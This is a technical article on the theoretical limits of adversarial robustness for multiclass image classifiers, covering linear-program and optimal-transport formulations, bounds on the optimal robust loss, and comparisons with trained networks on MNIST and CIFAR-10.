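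More classes widen the range. Suppose ten equally weighted examples from ten classes all lie at distance 2 from one another, which is possible in nine or more dimensions. Any two of their balls meet at ε = 1, but larger groups meet only at larger ε. When any m balls share a point but no m + 1 do, by symmetry the best choice is q = 1/m for every example, so L* = 1 − 1/m. Once ε reaches 1, the best hard classifier gets only one example right.

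| Balls that can meet at one point | Budget needed | Best soft loss | Best hard loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.155 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.225 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.265 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.342 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The range has a limit, however many classes there are. By Jung's theorem, if every two examples in a group conflict at a budget ε, the balls around all of them share a point by the time the budget reaches √2 ε.

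Under ℓ∞, the balls are cubes with parallel sides, and cubes that overlap in pairs always share a common point. Three points that conflict in pairs therefore also have a three-way conflict. Soft classifiers can still beat hard ones if the conflicts form a ring of five. For example, put class A at (0, 0) and (1.5, 1), class B at (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.6), and class C at (−0.3, 0.9), all equally weighted. At ε = 0.5, each point conflicts only with its two neighbours around the ring. Setting every q to 1/2 gives a loss of 1/2. A hard classifier can get at most two of the five points right, so its loss is at least 3/5.

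### Why the best hard classifier is difficult to find

The examples that a hard classifier gets right under attack form an independent set, a set of vertices in which no two conflict. Conversely, the construction above, with q = 1 on an independent set and q = 0 elsewhere, gives a hard classifier that gets every example in the set right under attack. The best hard classifier therefore corresponds to the independent set with the greatest total weight. Larger hyperedges don't affect this choice, because a set with no conflicting pairs contains no larger conflicts.

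With two classes, matching solves this problem quickly, but with three or more, finding the heaviest independent set is NP-hard in general. The soft problem is still a linear program, which standard solvers handle well if there aren't too many constraints. But the constraints come from hyperedges, and three classes with 1,000 examples each have about a billion possible hyperedges. Practical computations therefore often leave out the larger ones, which gives only a lower bound on L*.

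The set of achievable q vectors is a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. With three or more classes, some of its corners may not correspond to any hard classifier. For the triangle at ε = 1.1, one corner is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which is neither the q vector of a hard classifier nor an average of several such vectors.

### When randomising helps

A soft classifier that draws its label at random can therefore have a lower robust loss than any hard classifier, but only with three or more classes. For two classes, *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) shows how to turn an optimal soft classifier into an optimal hard one. For almost every threshold t between 0 and 1, the hard classifier that answers A wherever the soft classifier gives A a probability of at least t is also optimal.

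Averaging over a uniformly random threshold t shows why. If an A example has correct-classification probability q, the probability of A is at least q throughout its ball, so the hard classifier gets it right whenever t is at most q, which happens with probability q. For a B example, the probability of A never exceeds 1 − q, so the hard classifier gets it right whenever t is above 1 − q, again with probability q. Averaged over t, the hard classifiers therefore have the same robust loss as the soft one. None can do better than the optimum, so almost all must equal it. With three classes, one threshold no longer determines every label, and the triangle shows that no other rule can replace it.

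The benefit also depends on what the attacker knows. In the triangle at ε = 1.1, the attacker has to choose a midpoint before the classifier draws a label for it. If the classifier fixed all its random choices in advance and the attacker learned them, the attacker would face an ordinary hard classifier, whose loss is at least 2/3. Repeated attempts also weaken the defence. If the classifier draws a new label for each query, an attacker who submits the same midpoint three times gets at least one wrong answer with probability 7/8.

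The order of moves also matters for hard classifiers. Against an attacker who has committed to a random strategy, a hard classifier can do as well as a soft one by predicting the most likely class at each point. In the triangle, its loss is then 1/2, but an attacker who sees the classifier before choosing a strategy can raise this to 2/3. Hard classifiers with three classes therefore lack the equilibrium that Pydi and Jog proved exists for two. Soft classifiers keep it, because the covering strategy guarantees the attacker exactly L*.

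There is a limit to how much randomising can gain. It follows from a standard argument about vertex covers.

1. Keep only the pair constraints. The optimal loss of this smaller program is at most L*.
2. By a known theorem, the smaller program has an optimal solution in which every q is 0, 1/2 or 1. Let a be the total weight of the examples with q = 0 and b the total weight of those with q = 1/2. The loss is a + b/2.
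3. Build a hard classifier that gets right all the examples with q = 1 and, among those with q = 1/2, the heaviest class. None of these examples conflict, because an example with q = 1 can conflict only with examples whose q is 0.
4. The heaviest of at most K classes has at least b/K of the weight, so the hard classifier's loss is at most a + b(1 − 1/K).

This is at most 2(1 − 1/K) times the loss in step 2, so the best hard loss is at most 2(1 − 1/K) times L*. The factor is 1 for two classes, 4/3 for three and 1.8 for ten. The examples above with three and ten equidistant points reach it.

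This matters for the gap because evaluations usually treat a trained network as a hard classifier, while L* is the optimum over soft classifiers. If L* is zero, the best hard loss is also zero, and if L* is 0.05 with ten classes, the best hard loss is at most 0.09. So at budgets where L* is small, the difference between hard and soft classifiers can explain very little of a large gap.

### Optimal transport with many classes

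The linear program applies to finite datasets. For general distributions, *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) extended the optimal transport theory from two classes to K. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim worked independently of Dai and colleagues, and both groups arrived at the three-class triangle.

Let μ_i be the distribution of class i, scaled so that its total weight is the frequency of the class. The attacker moves each μ_i to a new distribution μ̃_i. Moving it costs C(μ_i, μ̃_i), which is 0 if no weight has to travel further than ε and infinite otherwise. Let λ be a distribution of weight that is at least as large as every μ̃_i everywhere, and write λ(X) for its total. Then

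1 − L* = min { λ(X) + Σ_i C(μ_i, μ̃_i) }, subject to λ ≥ μ̃_i for every class i

The minimum runs over λ and all the μ̃_i. Once the attacker has moved the classes, the best classifier picks the class with the most weight at each point. Its accuracy is the sum of these largest weights, which is also the smallest possible total for λ. The attacker therefore tries to make the classes overlap. In the triangle at ε = 1.1, the attacker moves 1/6 of weight from each example to each of two midpoints. The smallest λ then puts 1/6 on each of the three midpoints, for a total of 1/2. At ε = 1.155, the attacker moves all three examples to the centre, and the smallest λ has a total of 1/3.

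García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalised barycentre problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycentre is an average of several distributions, chosen to minimise the total cost of transporting them all onto it, and the distributions must have the same total weight. Here the classes can have different weights, each needs to cover only part of λ, and the total weight of λ is part of what the attacker minimises.

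The problem is equivalent to multimarginal optimal transport, in which a plan matches points from several distributions instead of two. For each non-empty set A of classes, a plan π_A groups together one point from each class in A. Each unit of weight in a group costs 1 + c_A, where c_A is the lowest total cost of moving all the points in the group to one place. With budget ε, c_A is 0 if the ε-balls around the points share a point and infinite otherwise. Together, the plans must use all the weight of every class. On a finite dataset, the weight that π_A gives to a group is the z_e of the corresponding hyperedge, so this is the same covering problem.

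The attacker sometimes does better with smaller groups. Suppose a, b and c come from three classes and share a point, and each also conflicts with one further example that conflicts with nothing else. If the attacker groups a, b and c together, the other three examples are left on their own, and the classifier gets four of the six right. If the attacker instead pairs each of a, b and c with its further example, the classifier gets only three right.

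The dual of the transport problem is a search over functions g_i, called potentials, defined on the inputs of each class. The goal is to maximise the total of g_i averaged over the data, while the potentials of any group of points from different classes add up to at most 1 + c_A. With the budget ε, this limit restricts only points whose balls meet, where it becomes the hyperedge constraint Bq ≤ 1, and each example's q is the value of g_i there.

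García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, who also extend the theory to losses such as cross-entropy, give the formula for recovering a classifier from the potentials:

f_i(x̃) = max{ 0, sup over x in class i of [ g_i(x) − c(x, x̃) ] }

Here c(x, x̃) is the cost of moving x to x̃. With the budget ε, f_i(x̃) is the largest potential among the class-i examples within ε of x̃, or zero if there are none. The proof of the linear program constructs the same classifier. The values f_i(x̃) at a point may sum to less than one, and the remaining probability can go to any class.

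The two theories thus agree on a finite dataset with a fixed budget for every example. The transport version also covers continuous data and attacks whose cost increases with distance. If the cost is a power of the distance, for instance, the attacker has one budget for the whole distribution and can move some examples far by leaving others in place. The linear program has the practical advantage of giving the exact value. García Trillos and colleagues computed their MNIST and CIFAR-10 examples with a Sinkhorn algorithm, which solves a smoothed version of the transport problem. They warn that general-purpose algorithms become very slow beyond about four classes.

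### Whether an optimal classifier exists

On a finite dataset, the construction above always produces an optimal soft classifier, and an optimal hard one exists because there are only finitely many independent sets. For continuous distributions, existence needs a proof. Without an attacker, choosing the most probable label at each input separately is optimal. Under attack, the choices at nearby inputs affect the same examples, so choosing the best label point by point is not enough, as *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) stresses. That paper gave sufficient conditions for an optimal classifier to exist when the attacker moves inputs within an ε-ball.

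García Trillos and colleagues (2023) proved that an optimal soft classifier exists for any number of classes in Euclidean space, and that it can be Borel measurable. The earlier results they cite covered only two classes and needed a larger family of measurable functions. With a fixed budget, the attacker's cost function jumps from zero to infinity at distance ε, so the formula for f_i may not give a measurable function. They replaced this cost function with a sequence of continuous ones, for which the formula works, and showed that the limit still gives a Borel measurable optimum.

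Their result on optimal hard classifiers covers only two classes because it relies on the threshold argument. An earlier technique for two classes also doesn't carry over directly, because it modifies the function for each class separately, and with more classes the modified probabilities can add up to more than 1.

García Trillos and colleagues also compared closed balls, which include points at distance exactly ε, with open balls, which exclude them. Both give the same optimal loss for all but countably many budgets. They differ, for example, when two equally weighted examples of different classes are 2ε apart, in which case the optimal loss is 1/2 for closed balls and 0 for open balls.

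L* can also jump when the data change slightly. In an example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), the closed balls of radius 1 around three examples of different classes share a point, and the optimal loss is 2/3. If the third example shifts, however slightly, so that its ball no longer touches the other two, the optimal loss drops to 1/3.

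## Computing the optimum on image datasets

With ten classes, the exact linear program is usually too large to write down. The CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 images in each class, which gives about 5,001^10, or 10^37, candidate hyperedges. At small budgets, the images in most of these are too far apart to conflict, but the number of real hyperedges grows quickly with ε. Dai and colleagues therefore solved the exact program only for three classes. For ten, they bounded the optimum from above and below, which takes less computation.

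### Finding the hyperedges

Under ℓ2, Dai and colleagues test whether three or more images from different classes form a hyperedge by comparing the radius of their smallest enclosing sphere with ε. They can compute this radius from the distances between the images alone, without using the thousands of pixel values.

Let D be the matrix of squared distances between n images. The centre of the sphere that passes through all of them is a weighted sum of the images, with weights α that add up to 1. Because the centre is equally far from every image, Dα has the same value c in every entry. Solving for c gives the squared radius:

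r² = c/2 = 1 / (2 · 1ᵀD⁻¹1)

Here the 1 on either side of D⁻¹ is a vector of ones. For an equilateral triangle with side length 2, D has zeros on the diagonal and 4 everywhere else. The formula gives r² = 4/3, or r ≈ 1.155, which is the budget at which the three balls in the earlier example first meet.

If no weight is negative, this sphere is the smallest one. If any weight is negative, as happens with an obtuse triangle, Dai and colleagues drop the images with negative weights and use the sphere through the rest. With four or more images, doing this once does not always give the smallest sphere, so a general program has to check the result.

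Every subset of a hyperedge is also a hyperedge, so a program can build larger hyperedges from smaller ones. It tests a set of three images only if every two of them conflict, and a set of four only if every three of them do. Under ℓ∞, it only needs to test pairs.

### Leaving out the larger hyperedges

Let L*(m) be the optimal loss when the program contains only hyperedges of at most m images, a restriction Dai and colleagues call truncating the hypergraph. Removing constraints cannot raise the optimal loss, so L*(2) ≤ L*(3) ≤ … ≤ L*(K) = L*.

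L*(m) is also the exact optimum of a game that is easier for the classifier. The attacker chooses a perturbed image and a list of m classes that includes the true one, and the classifier sees both. Suppose m = 2 and the attacker can move all three corners of the triangle to its centre. The classifier receives the centre and a list of two classes, and gives each class probability 1/2. Its loss is 1/2, compared with 2/3 without the list. The classifier can answer differently for each list, so the three-way constraint disappears and only the pair constraints remain.

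García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, prove a limit on how much truncation can lose. They start from the best attack and split the weight of every group of k > m images evenly among its subsets of m images. To keep every image covered, the smaller groups need k/m times as much weight in total. If Λ_k is the weight that the best attack gives to groups of k images, then

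L* − L*(m) ≤ Σ over k > m of (k/m − 1) Λ_k

In the triangle with a three-way conflict, Λ_3 is 1/3, so truncating to pairs loses at most 1/6. The actual difference, 2/3 − 1/2, is also 1/6. Truncation therefore loses little when the best attack rarely uses large groups, even if many exist.

The earlier proof comparing hard and soft classifiers started from the program with only pair constraints, so it also shows that L* is at most 2(1 − 1/K) times L*(2), or 1.8 times with ten classes.

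### Combining two-class optima

Fast matching algorithms can compute the optimal loss a_ij for every pair of classes i and j, which for ten classes means 45 two-class problems. Dai and colleagues combine the results into a lower bound for the full problem:

L*_co(2) = max over s of Σ_{i,j} P(i) a_ij s_ij

P(i) is the frequency of class i. The matrix s is symmetric, its entries are non-negative, and each row sums to 1. When the classes are equally frequent, this is a maximum-weight coupling, in which each class divides its weight among the classes it is hardest to separate from.

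This bound also corresponds to a game in which the classifier sees a list of two classes. Here the attacker must choose the list before seeing the image, knowing only the true class, and s_ij is the probability of listing j when the true class is i. Because s is symmetric, the list gives no information about which of its two classes is the true one.

Choosing the list so early can make the attacker much less effective. Suppose classes A, B and C have two equally weighted images each. One A conflicts with one B, the other B with one C, and the other C with the other A. No image is in more than one conflict, so L*(2) is 3/6, or 1/2. However, each pair of classes has only one conflict among its four images, so every a_ij is 1/4, and so is the coupling bound. The bound is lower because half the time the attacker lists a class that the image doesn't conflict with.

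### An upper bound from a random order

Any set of images without conflicts gives an upper bound on L*, but the heaviest such set is hard to find. Dai and colleagues instead generalise the Caro–Wei theorem, which guarantees a set of a certain size. Give every image v a weight w_v ≥ 0. Then some conflict-free set S has a total probability of at least

P(S) ≥ Σ_v p_v · w_v / (w_v + total w of v's neighbours)

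The sum includes only images with w_v > 0, and v's neighbours are the images it conflicts with. The proof builds S at random.

1. Draw images repeatedly, each with probability proportional to its w.
2. Put v in S if it turns up before any of its neighbours. Two conflicting images cannot both meet this condition, so S has no conflicts.
3. The first draw that lands on v or one of its neighbours decides whether v gets in. It lands on v with the probability given by the fraction in the formula.
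4. The sum is therefore the average total probability of S, and at least one possible S must reach the average.

Dai and colleagues use the q values from the L*(2) program as the weights. If every q value is 0 or 1, the images with q = 1 form a conflict-free set, the fraction is 1 for each of them, and the upper bound equals L*(2). The bound loosens when many values are 1/2. For example, an image with q = 1/2 and five neighbours at 1/2 enters S with probability 1/6.

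### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues computed these bounds on the full training sets for an ℓ2 attacker. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, they found about 3 million hyperedges of size three and 10 million of size four, but adding them to the program did not change the lower bound. At ε = 4, there were about a hundred times as many hyperedges as pairs, and they still made no noticeable difference.

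The computations left out hyperedges of five to ten images, so these comparisons don't directly measure their effect. The upper bound accounts for them because it holds for the full problem, and at small budgets it almost equals L*(2). At those budgets, conflicts among three or more classes therefore barely affect the optimum, and hard classifiers can do almost as well as soft ones. From about ε = 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, the upper bound rises sharply and no longer closely estimates the optimum.

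In the three-class problems, where L*(3) is exact, L*(2) and L*(3) begin to differ only when the loss exceeds about 0.4. Dai and colleagues saw the same pattern with another set of three classes, whose images were less similar and whose optimal loss rose more slowly.

The linear program's solutions help explain why so many hyperedges have no effect. With only pair constraints, the program has an optimal solution in which every q is 0, 1/2 or 1. A larger hyperedge can rule out this solution only if it contains at least three images with q = 1/2. Dai and colleagues found that values near 1/2 became common only at larger budgets. Even then, on MNIST, few of those images belonged to triangles with a three-way conflict, and adding the constraints for these conflicts changed the loss very little.

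They also computed truncated bounds for the CIFAR-100 training set, which has a hundred classes, and again found that larger hyperedges did not affect the result.

The running times make truncation to pairs attractive. These are the times for CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, on ten 2.4 GHz processors:

| Bound | Type | Time |
|---|---|---|
| L*(2), pairs only | Lower | 188 s |
| L*(3), up to three images | Lower | 10,414 s (2.9 hours) |
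| L*(4), up to four images | Lower | Unfinished after a day |
| Coupling of two-class optima | Lower | 328 s |
| Caro–Wei | Upper | 192 s |

The coupling bound took longer to compute than L*(2) here because the program solved the 45 two-class problems one after another, though it could solve them in parallel. Dai and colleagues could also compute this bound at larger budgets than the others. The bound was much looser than L*(2), so it is mainly useful where L*(2) takes too much computation.

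### Which classes conflict

An image first conflicts with another class when ε reaches half the distance to its nearest neighbour outside its own class. Dai and colleagues report the average of this ℓ2 distance for each class:

| MNIST digit | Distance | CIFAR-10 class | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | Plane | 8.96 |
| 1 | 4.33 | Car | 10.84 |
| 2 | 6.94 | Bird | 8.48 |
| 3 | 6.29 | Cat | 9.93 |
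| 4 | 5.72 | Deer | 8.22 |
| 5 | 6.29 | Dog | 10.04 |
| 6 | 6.42 | Frog | 8.72 |
| 7 | 5.52 | Horse | 10.05 |
| 8 | 6.29 | Ship | 9.23 |
| 9 | 5.15 | Truck | 10.91 |

On CIFAR-10, half the average distance ranges from 4.1 for deer to 5.5 for trucks, far above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Some images are much closer than average to another class, so the optimum starts to rise before ε reaches these values. But at ε = 2, the lower bound is still about zero on both datasets.

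Only a few pairs of classes have a high optimal two-class loss. On MNIST at ε = 3, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 have much higher losses than the rest. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, bird–deer has the highest loss, and bird–frog and deer–frog are also high. These three classes have the shortest average distances. Cats and dogs look alike to people, but they are not among the pairs with the highest losses because the calculation depends only on distances between pixel values.

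The digit 1 has the shortest average distance on MNIST but does not appear in either of the leading pairs. A likely reason is that many 1s share the same few nearest neighbours, so a classifier can resolve many conflicts by giving up a few images.

### Faster searches for an attack

Every valid attack gives a lower bound on the optimal loss, so an algorithm can search for good attacks without solving the full program. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues combine truncation with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds an entropy term of strength η to the attacker's problem. The weight of each hyperedge e then has an explicit formula:

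z_e = exp( (Σ_{v in e} g_v − 1) / η )

Each image v has one adjustable number g_v, which corresponds to q_v in the smoothed problem. The algorithm starts with every g_v at zero and finds the class whose images have total hyperedge weights furthest from their required weights p_v. It then adds η log(p_v / current total) to g_v for each image in that class, which corrects all those totals at once, and repeats with the class that is now furthest off. A final rounding step makes every total equal p_v exactly.

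For classes of similar size and a fixed budget per image, the number of operations needed to get within δ of the truncated optimum is at most of order

m²K² · (number of hyperedges) · log(Kn) / δ²

where n is the number of images per class. The cost is therefore nearly proportional to the number of hyperedges. With 100 images per class and hyperedges of up to three images, García Trillos and colleagues put the worst case at roughly 100^3 operations, compared with 100^9 for the linear program. The drawback is that smoothing makes the lower bound somewhat weaker. A smaller η reduces this error but takes longer, and values below about 0.01 can make the calculation numerically unstable.

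They tested both methods on ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 images per class and both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attackers. Limiting hyperedges to at most two images or at most three gave nearly identical bounds when the loss was below 0.3. Sinkhorn's results were close to the linear program's and took much less time to compute. It also still worked at budgets where they had to stop the linear program.

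On four classes with 50 images each, they could also compute the exact optimum. The pair-only bound matched it in almost every case up to a loss of about 0.3, then began to fall below it, especially under ℓ∞, where three images that conflict in pairs always conflict jointly too. The samples are small, but the results agree with those of Dai and colleagues on the full training sets.

It is less clear that truncation is safe with many classes and large budgets. *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (Penka, 2024) avoids truncation by searching for useful hyperedges of any size. The method relies on the fact that some optimal attack uses no more hyperedges than there are images.

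1. Start with each image on its own and solve the linear program for this small collection.
2. Pick a hyperedge that the current solution uses. Add an image from a new class, or exchange one of its images for another.
3. Keep the new set if it fits in a ball of radius ε.
4. After a number of trials, solve the enlarged program and repeat.

The lower bound can only rise as the collection grows, but it may stay below the optimum. Penka tested the method on 3,000 test images from thirty CIFAR-100 classes. At ε = 5.4, the largest hyperedges had eleven images, and an exhaustive search took about 45 minutes. The genetic search stayed within 1% of the exact optimum at every budget up to 5.4. At larger budgets, the exhaustive search was too slow and the genetic search did not converge.

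Penka also tried an attacker who is penalized for the squared distance each image moves instead of having a fixed budget. The linear program assigns each image a value, and a new hyperedge is worth adding only if its images' values add up to more than its coefficient in the objective. Discarding unused hyperedges keeps the program small. On the CIFAR-100 images, this version converged in under 400 seconds for weaker attackers, but it too slowed as the attacker became stronger.

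According to Penka, truncation would significantly underestimate the optimum on these images, but the paper gives no truncated result. The hyperedges of eleven images are weak evidence for this claim on their own, because the millions of hyperedges on CIFAR-10 mattered little. With thirty classes, L* is at most 1.93 times L*(2).

García Trillos and García Trillos extend the computation to cross-entropy. The constraints on q stay the same, but the program now maximises the weighted sum of log q_v instead of q_v. Truncation still gives a valid lower bound. Their synthetic example, with three classes of 20 points in the plane, is small enough for a general-purpose convex solver. They solved it for a series of losses between the 0-1 loss and cross-entropy, and found that starting each calculation from the previous solution made it much faster.

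## The measured gap with two, three and ten classes

Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) compared trained networks with the optimum for two classes, and Dai and colleagues (2023) did so for three and ten. Both groups calculated the optimum on training images and compared it with how well networks fit training images under attack. A network that fitted its training images as well as possible but failed on new ones would therefore have no gap.

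### Two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues took classes 3 and 7 from each of three datasets. These are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, cats and horses in CIFAR-10, and dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. The choice of classes was arbitrary, and other pairs gave similar results. The team computed the optimum for an ℓ2 attacker on 2,000 training images from each class and measured the networks' losses on the same data.

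For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network for 12 epochs, or passes through the data. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, for 200 epochs. Without an attack, the small network reached 99.9% accuracy on both of its tasks, and the ResNet-18 reached 97%. The researchers used PGD adversarial training for both networks and estimated the robust loss by running PGD from random starting points for at least ten steps.

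Training converged up to a budget of ε = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Within these budgets the networks had some robustness, but their losses were still above the optimum. The gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, a budget of 3.8 on MNIST changes each pixel by about 35 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, and 1.5 on CIFAR-10 changes each colour value by about 7 steps.

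Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training fails because, at these budgets, the attacker can bring a large share of the images close to the boundary between the classes. This is more plausible for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) used the same pairs of classes with 5,000 images per class and found that the optimum stays at about zero up to ε = 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. Training therefore still worked on MNIST at budgets where some errors are unavoidable, but failed on CIFAR-10 at less than half the budget at which unavoidable errors begin to matter. Training broke down first on CIFAR-10 even though its classes are the furthest apart of the three datasets, as reducing every classifier to guessing takes by far the largest ℓ2 budget there.

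As the budget grows, the two-class gap eventually shrinks and disappears, because the network's loss stays near 0.5 once it does no better than guessing, while the optimal loss rises towards 0.5. On CIFAR-10 just beyond ε = 1.5, the optimal loss is still about zero. If failed training leaves the network guessing, the gap is about 0.5, the largest possible for a network that does no worse than guessing.

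The 2021 experiments used ResNet-18 and the stronger AutoAttack, and again showed a gap in the 0-1 loss on training data. But the gap can close at small budgets. For cats and horses at ε = 1.0, the training loss fell to zero with both PGD training and TRADES.

Under ℓ∞, the comparison was less informative because the optimum was almost always zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the optimum is 0.5. On MNIST, the optimum stays near zero until ε is close to this value. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so two different digits almost always differ by close to 1 at some pixel, and they conflict only when ε is close to 0.5. García Trillos and García Trillos saw a related pattern in 2025 when they computed the ℓ∞ optimum for the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with 50 images of each. The optimum rose in steps,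 which they attribute to distances between images clustering around certain values.

Adversarial training was effective under ℓ∞ up to ε = 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the optimal robust classifier's error rose above zero only after ε = 0.2, but in 2019 no defence had shown robustness beyond ε = 0.1, which is about three times the RobustBench budget of 8/255.

### Three classes

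Dai and colleagues used the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST, and planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, with 1,000 training images per class and an ℓ2 attacker. At this size they could solve the full linear program, so they computed the exact optimum.

For MNIST, Dai and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers, of 20 and 50 channels, followed by a layer of 500 units and an output layer. For CIFAR-10 they used a much larger 28-layer network, WRN-28-10. They trained both with TRADES, for 20 epochs on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The training attack took 40 steps of size ε/30 on MNIST and 10 steps of size ε/7 on CIFAR-10, enough in both cases to reach the edge of the ε-ball from its centre. They then measured the robust loss with the cross-entropy version of APGD.

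On three CIFAR-10 classes, TRADES could not bring the loss much below 0.6 at a budget where the optimum is near zero. Guessing gives 0.667, so the network avoided only about a tenth of the errors that guessing would make. Another run, apparently on the same classes, reached a loss of 0.57 at ε = 3. At larger budgets, training generally failed to converge and the loss matched that of guessing.

When the optimum is exactly zero, any two training images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, and a simple classifier attains the optimum by giving each input the label of the nearest training image. The attacker can move an image by at most ε, so the altered image is still within ε of the original and more than ε from every image of another class. Its nearest training image therefore has the right label. This rule may do badly on new images, but it shows that a classifier can avoid all errors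 on the training set at such budgets.

On MNIST the gap was also large, even at small budgets. Dai and colleagues report the following optimal losses for the 3,000 training images:

| Budget ε | Optimal loss | Expected errors in 3,000 images | Gap if the network only guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.0020 | 6 | 0.665 |
| 2.5 | 0.0193 | 58 | 0.647 |
| 3.0 | 0.0877 | 263 | 0.579 |
| 3.5 | 0.2283 | 685 | 0.438 |
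| 4.0 | 0.4083 | 1,225 | 0.258 |

The last column is 2/3 minus the optimal loss. A gap is hard to interpret without knowing the budget ε. A network with a loss of 0.6 would have a gap of about 0.6 at ε = 2 but only 0.19 at ε = 4, even though its error rate would be the same.

The lowest loss a hard classifier can achieve is at most 4/3 of these soft optima, so the difference between hard and soft classifiers can account for at most 0.03 of the gap at ε = 3 and less than 0.001 at ε = 2.

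PGD training generally did worse than TRADES on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it could not fit the data at any budget Dai and colleagues tested. In the 2021 two-class experiments, PGD training did better than TRADES, which performed poorly at larger budgets. Neither method is reliably better, so measuring the gap with only one of them may overstate the gap that the best existing method would leave.

### Ten classes

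For ten classes, Dai and colleagues used the full training sets (60,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10) and the same network designs as before. They compared the trained networks with the lower bounds from truncated hypergraphs and the upper bound from the Caro–Wei theorem.

If L_low and L_up are the two bounds on the optimum, then

achieved loss − L_up ≤ gap ≤ achieved loss − L_low

Comparing the networks' losses with the lower bound alone could exaggerate the gap, because the true optimum might be well above that bound. Dai and colleagues found the losses were also far above the upper bound, on both datasets and even at small budgets.

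The upper bound also holds for hard classifiers, so at least one hard classifier has a much lower robust loss on these images than the trained network. The advantage of randomising therefore cannot explain the difference. The size of the gap is less certain above about ε = 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, where the upper and lower bounds diverge.

### Certified networks

Dai and colleagues also looked up the best certified networks on a public leaderboard. In the losses below, every image without a certificate counts as an error.

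| Dataset | Budget ε | Certified loss | Chance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The paper gives the optimum as 0 in all four cases. For MNIST at ε = 2.0, this must be rounded. On the full training set, the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone have an optimal loss of 0.0045 at that budget, and they make up almost a third of the images. Adding classes cannot remove the conflicts among these three, so the ten-class optimum is at least 0.001, which is negligible next to a loss of 0.44.

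These 2023 results measure the gap less directly than the attacks do, because a certified loss can overstate the true robust loss. Leaderboards of this kind also normally report results on test images, while the optimum is for training images, so part of the difference may come from errors on images the network hadn't seen.

The certified results answer one possible doubt about the other experiments, which is that an attack might exaggerate a network's weakness. These results measure the robustness that networks can provably achieve, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2.0 the best one covered only a fifth of the images.

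### The results side by side

| Classes | Data | Network and training | Loss measured with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | MNIST: 3, 7 (2,000 images each) | 3-layer network, PGD | PGD | Gap grows with ε; training fails beyond 3.8 |
| 2 | Fashion-MNIST: dress, sneaker (2,000 each) | 3-layer network, PGD | PGD | Gap grows with ε; training fails beyond 4.8 |
| 2 | CIFAR-10: cat, horse (2,000 each) | ResNet-18, PGD | PGD | Gap grows fastest; training fails beyond 1.5 |
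| 3 | MNIST: 1, 4, 7 (1,000 each) | Small convolutional network, TRADES | APGD | Large gap even at small ε |
| 3 | CIFAR-10: plane, bird, ship (1,000 each) | WRN-28-10, TRADES | APGD | Loss about 0.6 where the optimum is near 0 |
| 10 | MNIST: full training set | Small convolutional network, adversarial training | Attack | Loss far above the upper bound on the optimum |
| 10 | CIFAR-10: full training set | WRN-28-10, adversarial training | Attack | Loss far above the upper bound on the optimum |
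| 10 | MNIST | Best certified network | Certificate | 0.27 at ε = 1.52 and 0.44 at 2.0; optimum about 0 |
| 10 | CIFAR-10 | Best certified network | Certificate | 0.6 at ε = 1.0 and 0.8 at 2.0; optimum about 0 |

The attack-based results can understate the gap but not overstate it, because every error an attack finds is real and it may miss others. If an attack succeeds on 1,800 of 3,000 images at a budget where the optimal robust error is zero, the measured gap is 0.6. A stronger attack might also succeed on some of the other 1,200 images, but the 1,800 errors already found would still count.

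Sampling error does not weaken this conclusion when the optimal loss and the network's loss are computed on the same images. With two or three classes, the optimal loss is exact for those images, so the only uncertainty comes from the attack. With ten classes, subtracting the upper bound on the optimal loss from the network's measured loss still gives a value no larger than the true gap. The 2019 results probably understate the gap most, because plain PGD tends to miss more errors than APGD.

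Later research has made more progress on calculating the optimum than on measuring the gap. The 2025 paper by García Trillos and García Trillos presents the optimum as a benchmark for training robust models, but its experiments don't compare the optimum with any trained network. The evidence for a gap with more than two classes therefore appears to come mainly from Dai and colleagues.

### The claim about more classes

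Dai and colleagues describe the difference between the trained and optimal losses as "greatly exacerbated compared to the binary case". Their main example is the three-class CIFAR-10 problem, where the trained loss stays near 0.6 although the optimal loss is near zero. They take this as a sign that current methods struggle more to fit the training data when there are more classes. They took their two-class results from published work instead of training their own networks, so the two-class and multi-class results also differ in network, training method, attack and choice of classes.

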